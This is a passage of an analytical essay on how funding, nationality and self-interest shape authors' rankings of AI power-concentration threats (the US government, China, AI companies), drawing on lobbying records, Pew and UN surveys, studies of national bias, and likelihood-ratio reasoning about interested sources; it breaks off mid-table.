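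American companies are also easier for these authors to study. Their documents are in English, and US courts and agencies force them to disclose some of their secrets. Brennan and colleagues write that the public knows about many immigration enforcement tools only because of legal filings. A Chinese police database is much less likely to be revealed that way, so an author who counts documented abuses will tend to find more in the more open country. Records on China exist, such as the military contract notices behind the study that CSET cited, but a researcher has to look for them and be able to read them.

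Critics can also do more about American companies than about the Chinese government. AI Now's leaders advised the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, and the institute says it looks for "actionable policy windows". An American regulator can sue Google but has no power over China's Ministry of Public Security. It makes sense for a policy institute to focus on the problems it can best help fix, but those aren't necessarily the most dangerous.

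Brennan and colleagues' choice of advisers may reinforce their choice of subject. They thank about fifty people for contributions and feedback, many of them from unions, consumer groups and anti-monopoly organizations. None lists a China research center as an affiliation. Gebru is among the fifty, so her agreement with the paper about big technology firms is not entirely independent.

### Using China to argue against regulation

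The critics' main charge against the other camps is that talk of a race with China helps companies avoid regulation. AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) describes industry and national security figures citing the race to resist antitrust and privacy rules and to win more government support. According to Brennan and colleagues, opponents used this argument against a federal data protection law, a 2022 package of antitrust reforms and an AI accountability bill. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, says talk of a race also helps companies escape safety scrutiny of military AI.

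The best-documented example is the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Facebook, now Meta, helped to fund. Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust* dates the group's first advertisement to August 2020. The advertisement was a cheerful piece about technology keeping the country connected and did not mention policy. Campaign for Accountability's *How Facebook-Funded American Edge Project Spends its Millions* (2022), the press release for the same investigation, describes a later campaign that used small businesses and fear of China to turn lawmakers against antitrust enforcement.

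The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group* relays a CNBC report, based on an unnamed source, that Meta made an anonymous $34 million contribution to American Edge. The Quincy Institute found that defense contractors gave 50 think tanks slightly more than that over five years. Competition Policy International reports a watchdog's estimate that American Edge placed about $5.4 million in advertisements in a single year. The group also paid for opinion polls. A sponsored item in an Axios newsletter promoted one that claimed Democrats would lose their political advantage if they pursued strong technology regulation.

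American Edge later ran ads against AI regulation. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* counted more than 150 on Facebook between February and June, costing $150,000 to $190,000. The ads' recurring arguments were that AI regulation would hurt small businesses and that China would overtake the United States.

The motive is clearer in a related campaign that the consulting firm Targeted Victory ran for Facebook, which the Washington Post described in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022). In a leaked email, one of the firm's directors wrote that it needed to get out the message that Meta was the current punching bag but the foreign-owned app TikTok was "the real threat". The firm also encouraged its campaigners to use TikTok to deflect attention from Meta's privacy and antitrust problems.

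This is industrial distraction, like Coca-Cola's research on exercise, and it works whether or not TikTok is dangerous. The emails show why Meta's consultants warned about a Chinese-owned company, but not that the warnings were false.

Meta may also have been less worried about Beijing than its campaigns suggested. Fortune (2025) reported Senate testimony by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director, who accused executives of secretly undermining US national security to build an $18 billion business in China. Facebook fired her in 2017 and Meta has tried to discredit her account, so her claims need documentary support.

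Many people who talk about an AI race have other reasons. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes officials and advisers with a background in AI risk, including Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, key members of the Biden administration began to worry that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and the idea spread that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. People who sincerely believe this can still give companies a useful argument.

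The race also hurts part of the industry. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that the data center company Oracle, like Nvidia, is unhappy about the limits on chip exports. This suggests that the race is not only a lobbying tactic, since the industry would be unlikely to keep using a tactic that hurts its own leading chip designer.

### Safety research and present harms

Gebru and Torres extend the complaint about distraction to AI safety. They see much of the field as part of the same wealthy movement that is trying to build AGI. According to Time, Gebru's institute studies the poorly paid workers, many of them in the Global South, on whom AI companies depend. Concern about a future catastrophe can draw attention away from such workers.

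Brennan and colleagues make a similar argument without drawing on the history of eugenics. They say that in 2023 fears of human extinction often drew policymakers' attention away from harms that companies were already causing, and that warnings about all-powerful AI also made flawed products look impressive.

The critics' own account of SB 1047, a California bill, counts against the idea that fears about advanced AI only help AI companies. The bill would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the industry fought it "with all their might", and the governor vetoed it. Moskovitz's money also supported much of the research behind Forethought's report on coups, so safety funding can both distract from present harms and pay for work that companies dislike.

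### The charge of naivety about China

Arthur Herman, a historian at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, writes that the threat from AI comes from Beijing, not from Silicon Valley or big technology firms. Another Hudson Institute article contrasts American worries about biased chatbots with China's AI-powered police surveillance and its use of AI in Xinjiang, home of the Uyghurs.

Atkinson makes an economic version of the charge. ITIF's *Antitrust Can Hurt U.S. Competitiveness* (2021) says that critics want to break up large American firms and still compete with China, but that past antitrust cases against RCA, AT&T and Xerox helped European and Japanese rivals. ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (2024) argues that only very large companies earn enough to pay for the necessary research. Foreign firms did gain ground after the antitrust cases, but this does not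 show how the American industries would have done without the cases.

A recent version of the charge concerns data centers. The Washington Examiner's *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026) points out that Chinese state media run stories about the electricity American data centers use, and warns that China will build whatever Americans don't. State media can repeat a true complaint for bad reasons, so their coverage doesn't show that the complaint is wrong. But Brennan and colleagues do want to stop or slow new data centers until protections for residents and the environment are in place, and such a delay could give China an advantage.

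Together these arguments make a serious case. American courts, voters and reporters can act against an American company, but they could do little about a Chinese government with a commanding lead in AI. A policy that weakens American companies might therefore replace a danger Americans can check with one they can't. Critics who ignore this risk would be naive even if they were right about every company they name.

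How much the cost matters depends on the size of each effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking up the largest firms would cut the chance of a company escaping all checks from 6 percent to 3 percent, but raise the chance of the Chinese state dominating other countries from 4 percent to 5 percent. The breakup is worthwhile if

3 × harm of company rule > 1 × harm of Chinese dominance,

which holds unless Chinese dominance would be more than three times as bad. If the breakup raised the Chinese risk by three points instead of one, it would be worthwhile only if company rule were the worse of the two outcomes. Neither Herman nor Brennan and colleagues offer figures like these, so readers can't tell how far apart they are.

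### What the critics assume about China

Brennan and colleagues don't deny that the Chinese state is a threat. They report that Chinese state-backed hackers breached Microsoft's systems and got into the emails of top US officials. But they refer to a "so-called" race and "purportedly dangerous" AI tools, which suggests that they consider the threat smaller than Washington does. Their chapter on the arms race covers who profits from it and doesn't estimate what Beijing would do with better AI.

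Other critics have openly called the danger exaggerated. In *Fear itself is the real threat to democracy* (2021), a Guardian columnist found "pathological anxiety about China" throughout the report of the AI commission that Schmidt chaired. That is a judgment about evidence, and new evidence could prove it wrong.

AI Now focuses on American firms mostly because it is interested in policies it can change. It still needs to consider China when it recommends a policy, because a pause on data centers or a forced sale of cloud businesses would affect foreign rivals whether or not the institute discusses them. Anyone who recommends these measures is assuming that the effect abroad is small or worth accepting.

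The critics give reasons for that assumption. Brennan and colleagues argue that competition produces more innovation than a few bloated giants can, and point to the chip designer Arm, which did well after its sale to Nvidia fell through. Jake Sullivan, who is hard to call naive about China because he later helped design Biden's chip export controls, said in 2021 that America's technology leadership had to rest on "competition, not on concentration". Laskai and Foster (2024), who quote him, see a difficulty, because that leadership currently depends on the same large companies that antitrust would target. Even if competition helps eventually, a breakup could do harm in the meantime.

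In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman argues that breaking up and regulating big tech firms would strengthen national security. He argues that concentration leaves the government dependent on a few contractors, and that many of the largest firms operate in China and want to expand there. The Microsoft breach supports his point about dependence, although several smaller suppliers might have had worse security.

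Sarah Miller, who runs the anti-monopoly group American Economic Liberties Project, told Common Dreams (2022) that technology companies were exploiting fear and the authority of national security arguments to get around antitrust law. American Edge shows she had grounds for suspicion. But her reply concerns the companies' motives, and Atkinson's argument about research budgets could be sound regardless of who funded it.

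Some specialists on China also reject the idea of a race without playing down the Chinese state. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes a Communist Party determined to keep its monopoly on power, and argues that talk of a race obscures how differently China's state and society approach AI. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* objects that no laboratory keeps a lead for long. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

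OpenRouter's users are a small and unusual part of the market, since most people go directly to a product such as ChatGPT. If the pattern is more general, it supports the critics' case, because a few months' delay in the United States would be less likely to give Beijing permanent dominance. It also makes a list of American companies look incomplete, because Chinese developers would be gaining influence over users far outside China, under a government that American antitrust law can't reach.

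## How an author's nationality affects which state is named

An author in Kenya or France may see the United States and China as foreign powers that no regulator at home can control. The American authors discussed so far argue mostly about whether the Chinese government or an American company is the greater danger, but an author from another country can just as easily name the US government.

Of the four groups, non-US authors have the least in common. A Chinese professor, a French official and a Kenyan lawyer may share only that they aren't American. The evidence about nationality is also less direct than the evidence about funding. It comes mainly from an opinion poll, a UN survey of experts with questions about "state actors" that didn't name any, and studies of how Americans rate and report on foreign governments.

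### Why nationality might matter

Countries face different dangers, so two authors may disagree because each is right about their own country. Mexico is far more exposed to American power than to Chinese power, and Taiwan is in the opposite position. If a Mexican author ranks the United States first and a Taiwanese author ranks China first, both are answering the question "who could harm us?", and neither is necessarily biased. A reader in a third country can't simply adopt either answer.

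The languages an author reads affect which evidence they see. Someone who reads only English will find American abuses better documented than Chinese ones, as the academic critics do, but may also think worse of China because foreign reporters covering it write about little except its abuses.

People who call an author biased by nationality usually mean that the author is loyal to their own country. This loyalty can be deliberate patriotism or a habit of assuming that one's own government means well. It is hard to detect, because a loyal author may publish the same ranking as one who has simply read different newspapers.

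Authors also write for particular readers. A think tank that wants the US Congress to act has a reason to name a threat that Congress is willing to act against. Someone writing for the United Nations needs both the US and Chinese governments to keep listening, so may prefer not to name either one.

Law matters most in mainland China, where inciting subversion of state power is punishable by prison. An author in Shanghai who called the Chinese Communist Party the world's most dangerous user of AI would risk losing their job and possibly their freedom. The risk depends more on where authors live than on their citizenship. A Chinese citizen at a Canadian university can write more freely, though they may still be cautious if they have relatives in China.

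Studying emigrants could help researchers separate the influence of legal risk from that of loyalty and language. A Chinese researcher in Toronto and one in Shanghai share a nationality and a first language but face different legal risks. If their rankings differed, loyalty and language would be poor explanations, although people who emigrate may have had different opinions before they left.

### Public trust in 25 countries

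Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) report the best figures on how opinion differs between countries in *How People Around the World View AI*. They work for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organization, which surveyed 28,333 adults in 24 countries and 3,605 in the United States between January and April 2025. Pew asked respondents how much they trusted the country they lived in, the European Union (EU), the United States and China to regulate AI effectively.

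The table shows the percentage of people with at least some trust in each. The last row gives the medians across the 25 countries.

| People in | Own country | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Canada | 64 | 57 | 33 | 17 |
| Mexico | 50 | 35 | 24 | 38 |
| France | 47 | 47 | 21 | 17 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
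| Indonesia | 74 | 58 | 54 | 64 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| Median of 25 countries | 55 | 53 | 37 | 27 |

Majorities in Nigeria, Israel (70 percent), India, Kenya (62), South Korea (58), Hungary (56) and Indonesia trusted the United States, as did exactly half of respondents in South Africa. But majorities in Nigeria, Kenya, Indonesia and South Africa also trusted China. Respondents could trust both states, whereas an author who ranks them has to put one above the other.

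Some of the results suggest that people trust a great power less when it is nearby. Mexicans trusted China more than the United States, while people in India, Japan and South Korea trusted the United States much more than China. Canadians don't fit this pattern, because they border the United States and still trusted it about twice as much as they trusted China. Japan and South Korea are also American allies, so their answers could reflect fear of China, friendship with the United States, or both.

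Only 13 percent of Americans trusted China, but trust was also low in Poland (13 percent), Sweden and Australia (15 percent each), and Japan (7 percent). Americans and Europeans differed more about the United States. Forty-four percent of Americans trusted it, compared with 21 to 37 percent of people in nine of the ten European countries surveyed. If authors resemble the public, an American and a European should disagree more about how dangerous the United States is than about how dangerous China is.

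But people didn't always favor their own side. In the nine EU countries surveyed, the median share who trusted the EU was 54 percent, only slightly above the 48 percent in countries outside it. Among those nine, the share ranged from 38 percent in Greece to 71 percent in Germany. Greeks, Kenyans and Nigerians trusted their own country less than they trusted the EU, the United States or China.

Political leaning can matter more than nationality. In the United States, 54 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners trusted the country to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. That 18-point gap is more than twice the difference between Americans as a whole and the median of the other 24 countries (36 percent). In Australia, 53 percent of people on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 percent on the left.

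A Republican was president during the survey, and in most countries supporters of the governing party were more trusting than others. The American split might therefore reverse under a Democratic president. An American author's ranking of "the US executive" could change in the same way, either out of party loyalty or because one president is more dangerous than another.

These figures are only an indirect guide to how experts rank threats. Pew asked whether a government could regulate AI effectively, which is partly a question about competence. Someone who considers the Chinese state very capable of controlling AI companies may fear it for that reason, and a Greek who distrusts the Greek government may think it too disorganized to be oppressive. Poushter and colleagues also found that trust closely follows people's general opinion of each power. In Turkey, for example, 57 percent of those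 with a favorable view of the United States trusted it on AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavorable view. Few respondents will have studied AI policy, and the survey did not include China.

### The UN's survey of experts

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, includes a survey that asked a closer question. In May 2024, UN staff asked experts how worried they were that each of 14 kinds of harm from AI would become substantially worse over the next 18 months. The 348 respondents came from 68 countries and included 72 Americans and 14 Chinese. They rated their concern from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned).

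Annex E of the report divides the answers by region of nationality. The answers on two of the 14 harms roughly indicate which kind of actor respondents consider dangerous. These harms are states intentionally using AI in ways that harm individuals, and companies intentionally using it in ways that harm customers or users.

| Region of nationality | Experts | Use by states | Use by companies | Difference |
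|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 175 | 3.80 | 3.54 | +0.26 |
| Africa | 67 | 4.10 | 3.94 | +0.16 |
| Asia-Pacific | 63 | 3.57 | 3.77 | −0.20 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 30 | 4.00 | 3.90 | +0.10 |
| Eastern Europe | 13 | 3.46 | 3.38 | +0.08 |

African experts gave high ratings to most harms, so their 4.10 doesn't mean they single out states. The last column partly corrects for this by comparing each group's two answers. Only the Asia-Pacific experts worried more about companies than about states.

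One would expect this reversal if some of the region's experts were reluctant to criticize their governments, but the 14 Chinese experts could hardly account for it alone. If the other 49 experts in the region rated both harms at 3.77, the Chinese experts would have had to average about 2.9 for use by states, below "somewhat concerned", to bring the regional figure down to 3.57. The reversal may also be chance, since the groups are small and the published averages have no margins of error.

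The survey groups experts by UN region, so its results don't show whether Americans answered differently from other experts, which is the comparison that matters most for the United States. "Western Europe and others" includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Turkey. The group's published average of 3.80 for concern about use by states would be the same if its 72 Americans had averaged 3.5 and the other 103 experts 4.0. The survey also didn't ask which states the experts had in mind, so a Nigerian and a German who both chose "very concerned" may have been thinking of different governments, perhaps including their own.

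Inequality arising from who controls and owns AI, another of the 14 harms, is closer to the concentration of power itself. Experts from the "Western Europe and others" group rated it 4.06 on average, everyone else rated it 4.14, and both groups ranked it second. The two groups therefore largely agreed that unequal control of AI is a serious danger, though their answers don't show whose control they feared.

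UN staff invited people from their own contacts and then asked respondents for more names, so this is not a random sample of the world's experts. It includes 38 people from outside the "Western Europe and others" group who live in one of that group's countries. Comparing these 38 people's answers with those of compatriots at home would be a small version of the emigrant test.

### Tests of American raters

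Political scientists have tested more directly whether Americans favor friendly states. Freedom House, a Washington organization that long received much of its money from the US government, scores countries on political rights and civil liberties. In a 2016 article, Nils Steiner asked whether Freedom House gave higher scores to countries with closer ties to the United States.

Higher Freedom House scores for American allies would not by themselves show bias, because the United States may choose democracies as friends. Steiner therefore used other indices of democracy as a benchmark. Suppose that, based on those indices, an American ally and an opponent should both score 5 out of 10, but Freedom House gives the ally 6 and the opponent 4. Steiner tested whether such gaps (here +1 and −1), across many countries and years, correlated with measures of a country's relations with the United States,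 such as how similar its alliances were to American ones.

Steiner found strong and consistent evidence that Freedom House's scores for the years before 1988 were substantially biased toward America's friends. The results from 1989 onward were less consistent but still suggested a bias. An earlier version of the study, *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores* (2011), calls the later bias "smaller, but still existent". The end of the Cold War may have reduced it, but Freedom House also changed the survey's coordinator at about that time, so better methods could be the reason. Most of the later data stop in 2000, and Steiner warns against applying the result to recent scores.

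He also considers the innocent explanation that Freedom House measures democracy better than the other indices do, and that the United States prefers countries that really are more democratic. He finds this implausible because the same pattern appears against several benchmarks and with several measures of friendship. His measure of friendship, similarity of alliances, also has faults. It places Saudi Arabia and Kuwait among the countries furthest from the United States in 2000, although many people would call them strategic allies.

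The benchmarks may share some of the bias. Colgan (2019), in *American Bias in Global Security Studies Data*, argues that Polity, a widely used democracy index and one of Steiner's benchmarks, contains questionable judgments that lean toward the United States. He argues the same about two other datasets, on who won past wars and on the spread of nuclear weapons. If Polity and Freedom House both rate American allies too favorably, comparing them will reveal only the difference between them, so Steiner's method could understate the bias.

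Colgan uses "bias" to mean that people of other nationalities might, on average, classify the same events differently, because Americans tend to have predispositions that others lack. He adds that other nationalities have predispositions of their own. To show that this matters, he reanalyzed a study of the "resource curse", the idea that oil and mineral wealth harms a country's politics. Coding the data differently cast substantial doubt on the study's conclusions.

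His three examples can't show how common such judgments are, and he claims only that they may point to a wider problem. A stronger test would give American and foreign experts the same cases, hide the countries' names from some of the experts, and compare their scores. Nobody can use either scholar's findings to calculate how far American authors misplace China or the United States in a ranking of AI threats.

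Colgan edited a special issue of the journal that published his article. Brown University's Watson Institute (2019) said in announcing the issue that national bias could affect all scholars, but that American bias matters more because Americans play such a large part in the field. The same reasoning applies to surveys of AI experts, because averaging their answers can't remove a bias that most of them share.

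### What newspapers report

An author with no national loyalty could still absorb one from the news. *Government Distortion in Independently Owned Media*, by Qian and Yanagizawa-Drott, compares American news coverage of foreign governments' human rights abuses from 1946 to 2010 when their countries did and did not have a seat on the UN Security Council. A seat gives a government a vote that the US government may need, or may want to discredit.

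American coverage of a country's abuses increased when the country joined the council if it was not allied with the United States, and fell if it was a close ally. American foreign policy's influence on what independent newspapers print explains this difference better than editors finding council members more newsworthy, which should have increased coverage of both groups.

*Capturing the Fourth Estate* reports a similar pattern in how often five major US newspapers mentioned foreign leaders between 1960 and 2015. The more often a country voted differently from the United States in the UN General Assembly, the more its human rights violations affected coverage of its leader.

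Anyone who relies on these American newspapers, whatever their nationality, will probably read more about abuses in China than about equally serious ones in an autocracy friendly to the United States. Both studies end before the current AI boom, but if the pattern has continued, authors may underrate the risk from allied governments that are buying advanced AI, such as the Gulf monarchies.

Academic journals seem less vulnerable. *US Dominance in International Relations and Security Scholarship in Leading Journals* found that the United States receives far more attention than any other country. Otherwise, a country's population and the size of its economy largely explain how much scholars write about it. The paper found little sign of a preference for English-speaking countries, and only weak evidence that closer links with the United States bring a country more attention. These findings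 are reassuring about which countries scholars study, but they do not show whether scholars judge those countries fairly.

### Three texts from outside the United States

In 2026, authors in China, Canada and India wrote about the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. None published a numbered ranking, but each text gives some idea of what its author considers the main problem.

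In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, Bradley McNeil (2026) blames large technology companies in rich countries. He is a doctoral candidate at McMaster University in Canada with a grant from a Canadian public research council. He argues that a country whose own companies build its data centers can still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The UN wants a global fund to give poorer countries access to AI. McNeil expects such a fund to deepen their dependence if technology companies supply the money, computing power and training.

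McNeil's academic field, which includes the politics of private platforms, explains his conclusion at least as well as living in Canada does. Canada depends heavily on American technology, which could explain why every company in his example is American. But Brennan and colleagues, who work at an American institute, name most of the same companies.

Aishwarya Narayanan, a lawyer and trade policy analyst in New Delhi, and Danish, a program officer at the South Centre, write in a South Centre policy brief that the many international meetings on AI have produced rules that marginalize the priorities of developing countries. They want those countries to help create AI instead of only consuming it. They see exclusion as the problem, whereas McNeil thinks that bringing more countries into today's AI economy may strengthen the companies that dominate it.

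The South Centre is an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, so it has an obvious reason to emphasize their exclusion and little reason to describe one of its members as a danger. The brief also praises the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026 as a "defining global inflection point". An author in New Delhi may well be proud of the summit, but there were other reasons to praise it. It was the first in its series to take place in the Global South, and 92 countries had signed its declaration by March.

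A commentary from Fudan University, a state university in Shanghai, welcomes the UN panel's first report and praises experts from different countries for reaching a high degree of scientific consensus so quickly. In explaining the report's value, it blames no particular government or company. It also describes the report as independent and non-politicized, a description McNeil disputes because he thinks that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is always political.

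The Fudan commentary's restraint could come from Chinese law or from a wish to support a forum where China has an equal seat. But people of any nationality who comment on a UN report often write in the UN's style, and that explanation is just as likely.

The UN's experts show the effect of intended readers more clearly. According to a UN transcript, a speaker for the panel called governments its "primary audience" at the report's launch. Its co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, told the Inter Press Service that "a handful of companies and a handful of countries" were making the most important decisions about humanity's future. She could have named the United States and China, which together accounted for 88 percent of notable AI models. By the news agency's figures, American institutions had produced 59, Chinese ones 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. UNRIC's *AI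 explained*, a UN summary of the panel's report, puts the American share of leading AI supercomputing power at about three-quarters.

These figures also give foreign authors a good reason to name the United States first if they are asking who holds the most power over AI now. They can reach that answer without an anti-American bias. Such a bias might affect whether they also assume that the country with the most computing power is the most likely to abuse it.

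### Whether American authors exempt their own state

The charge that scholars in powerful countries overlook their own side's power is much older than the debate about AI. *Forget the 800-pound gorilla* (2019), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, quotes the historian E. H. Carr, who in the 1970s dismissed the study of international relations in English-speaking countries as the study of "the best way to run the world from positions of strength". The post also cites Ido Oren, who argued that American security and economic interests shaped political science during the world wars and the Cold War.

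In the AI debate, the charge of overlooking one's own state best fits *Superintelligence Strategy*, which leaves out the danger from an American president. Clark's testimony has a similar gap. In both cases, the authors had companies or clients with a stake in the US government's goodwill, so neither example proves that nationality was responsible.

American authors can reply that their country should rank below China. The United States has competitive elections, independent courts and a press that exposes abuses, while the Chinese Communist Party has already removed most such checks. This is a strong argument that China is more repressive today, but a weaker one about the future, because AI may erode the American checks too.

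Another reply is that Americans constantly criticize their own government. Pew, for example, found that 47 percent of Americans did not trust their country to regulate AI. Amodei ranks democracies second among those who might use AI to concentrate power, and Brennan and colleagues describe in detail how American agencies use AI against immigrants. So the charge is false of American authors as a group, though it can still be true of a particular text.

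A reader can check whether a text applies the same standard to both countries. An author who counts Chinese facial recognition as evidence of danger should also consider the database Palantir maintains for American immigration officers. The author may conclude that American courts make the database much less dangerous, but should give that reason rather than omit the example.

### Whether Chinese authors repeat an official line

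American critics often discount Chinese authors because the state limits what they can publish. They are partly right. If an author in mainland China never names the Communist Party as a threat, readers can infer almost nothing about the author's view of the party, because authors who fear it and authors who admire it would both leave it out. Readers can infer more when an American author leaves out the White House, because that author was freer to name it.

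Official pressure on Chinese authors matters most for judgments about the party's intentions, which outside readers can do little to check. Other claims in a Chinese text can still be useful. The legal limits give an author no reason to invent a count of data centers, for example, and a foreigner can often check one.

An author may also agree with their government's position for good reasons. The United States openly uses export controls to restrict China's access to advanced chips, so a Chinese researcher who can't get the hardware for an experiment can conclude from experience that American power over AI is a problem. Similarly, an American may agree with Washington about Chinese surveillance after reading the evidence.

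Authors outside mainland China face fewer legal limits on what they write but may have other loyalties. Emigrants and exiles often know the Chinese state well and can describe it freely, but some left because they opposed it. Their accounts can supply what authors in mainland China leave out, but they are not a neutral sample of Chinese opinion.

### Authors who name their own government

Few published rankings of who might use AI to concentrate power seem to put the author's own government first. Carr, who was British, comes close in an older debate because his criticism included British scholars, but he was not ranking threats. Amodei doesn't say whether the democracies that worry him include his own. Brennan and colleagues name the US government but put the companies first.

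Fearing one's own government most is more common than the rankings suggest. Kenyans, Nigerians and Greeks all trusted their own country least of the four powers Pew asked about. People with this fear may also be missing from the rankings because they write about their government as a matter of civil liberties or police powers, which doesn't require comparing it with China or a technology company.

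Such authors can be wrong too. Someone who has fought one government for years may exaggerate its abilities or know little about foreign ones. In a democracy, attacking the party in power can also bring readers and donations, so an American who names the White House first may gain from it, especially among supporters of the opposition. An author living in Shanghai who named the Chinese Communist Party first would risk a great deal for very little gain.

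## How much to discount a single interested author

An author in Shanghai who ranked the Chinese Communist Party first would be taking a personal risk, and that ranking would deserve careful consideration. Most rankings come from authors who risked much less, some of whom stood to gain, so readers have to decide how much of such a ranking to believe.

### Why an interest does not refute a claim

Arguing that a claim is false because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagree about selling chips to China, and each man's opinion suits his company. If an interest made an opinion false, both would be wrong, which is impossible because they give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question.

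An author's interest can still be relevant, though it is hard to know when. According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton thinks attacks on a person are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when they bear on the point at issue. Wikipedia's *Ad hominem* similarly states that a charge of bias can be part of a sound argument.

Hitchcock, in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?*, distinguishes doubting a statement that rests on someone's word from responding to an argument. Amodei's reason for fearing democratic governments is that AI tools need very few operators, and anyone can assess that reason without knowing who employs him. If he instead asked readers to take his word that Anthropic's managers would never misuse its models, his job would matter a great deal, because readers would have only his word to go on.

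Readers may find the distinction hard to keep to. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognize it is irrelevant. A reader who hears "he would say that, he sells drones" may think less of a good argument about drones. Reading the argument before looking up the author's funding helps.

### What a reader can check

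Most rankings mix facts, reasoning and judgment, sometimes in one paragraph. When Amodei ranks China first, readers can check what he says about its current position in AI against published models and benchmarks, but its chance of overtaking the United States is a forecast. His statement that the Chinese Communist Party has "hands down the clearest path" to AI-enabled totalitarianism combines judgments about the party's aims, means and obstacles, and no record could prove it right or wrong.

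Readers should discount an interested author least on facts that others can verify, such as the Chinese military contract notices that CSET cited. The author's interest may still have influenced which facts to include. Readers can also check reasoning, such as Davidson's multiplication for the chance of an AI-enabled coup and whether he left out a step, but they can't check the two guesses of 40 percent that went into it.

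Some of an interested author's factual claims deserve the same discount as its judgments, because outsiders can't check them. Anthropic's private tests of DeepSeek's model, for example, produced exact numbers, but outsiders have to take them on trust.

Rival interests may help to bring out evidence that can be verified. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied people who supply verifiable information to influence a decision. They found that a decision maker who is strategically sophisticated and well informed about both the subject and the parties' preferences may get all the relevant information even without competition between the parties.

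A reader who knows what an interested author could disclose treats silence as evidence. If an AI company could publish records of who uses its most capable internal systems but offers only a general assurance, this reader will suspect that the records look bad. A company with good records therefore has a reason to publish them. This only works if readers know that such records exist, since otherwise they won't notice the omission.

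Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties can reduce or even remove a reader's need for expertise if their interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out. It can do the same if the reader is trying to advance the parties' welfare. In other settings, competition is not enough to protect less sophisticated readers, because readers also need a sophisticated skepticism.

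Anthropic and Nvidia have opposed interests in chip exports, so they should bring out many of the verifiable facts about that policy. They have much less reason to compete in publishing evidence about the danger from AI company heads, since Nvidia sells chips to AI companies and has agreed to invest in Anthropic. Neither company can produce verifiable evidence of what a party leader or chief executive will want in ten years. Readers therefore have to take much of a ranking on trust, even when its authors have vigorous opponents.

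### Why unexpected advice is worth more

When readers can't check a claim, it matters whether the author's position made it predictable. Calvert (1985) showed that a rational decision maker may do well to consult a biased adviser, even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied Calvert's model to foreign policy. A biased adviser who makes an unexpected recommendation warns the decision maker of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser can't.

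Suppose a president considering an air strike consults a general who favors nearly every strike. If the general objects, the plan is probably terrible. The same objection from a neutral adviser is less alarming, because that adviser objects to many plans, including some that are only mediocre. But the president learns almost nothing if the general recommends going ahead.

Models differ on which biased sources to choose. In Calvert's model, a decision maker may sensibly prefer advisers who share their existing leaning, because dissent from those advisers would be striking. *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information* (2020) models readers who consult several sources about which of two events happened. These readers make the fewest errors by choosing sources fully biased against the event that seemed more likely beforehand, so a report that this event happened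 goes against the source's bias.

A pundit at the other extreme would publish the same opinion whatever the facts. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (2013) states formally that such a publication conveys no information. It also describes sources with unknown preferences as less informative, which is a good reason to want funding disclosed.

A predictable author may still be worth reading. In *A Valuable Asset in Your Intellectual Portfolio is Not the Same as*, a forum discussion of whom to take advice from, a commenter gave the example of Chicago School scholars, who want to permit certain business practices in almost every case. Learning that one of them would permit such a practice didn't help the commenter, but their arguments and evidence could. Similarly, a defense analyst who always names China may still offer useful arguments and evidence.

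### Two cases with numbers

A likelihood ratio puts a figure on how informative a statement is. It measures how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = probability of the statement if the claim is true ÷ probability of the statement if it is false

The statement supports the claim if the ratio is above 1, counts against it if the ratio is below 1, and should not change anyone's mind if the ratio is 1.

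Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that China is the largest risk, and then a defense-linked author ranks China first. The reader guesses that such an author would have a 95 percent chance of doing so if China is the largest risk, and an 80 percent chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19.

In 1,000 hypothetical situations that look the same to the reader, China is the largest risk in 300, and the author names it in 285 of those. The author also names China in 560 of the 700 situations where it is not the largest risk. The author is therefore right in 285 of the 845 situations where they name China, or 34 percent. The reader started at 30 percent, so they should become only slightly more worried about China.

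Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI companies are the largest risk, and an employee of one then names them first. Few employees would do this, so the reader puts the probability of an employee doing so at 0.30 if the claim is true and 0.05 if it is false, a ratio of 6. In 1,000 such cases, the employee would name the companies in 90 of the 300 where the claim is true and 35 of the 700 where it is false. The claim is therefore true in 90 of the 125 cases where the employee names the companies, or 72 percent.

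| | Defense-linked author and China | Company employee and AI companies |
|---|---|---|
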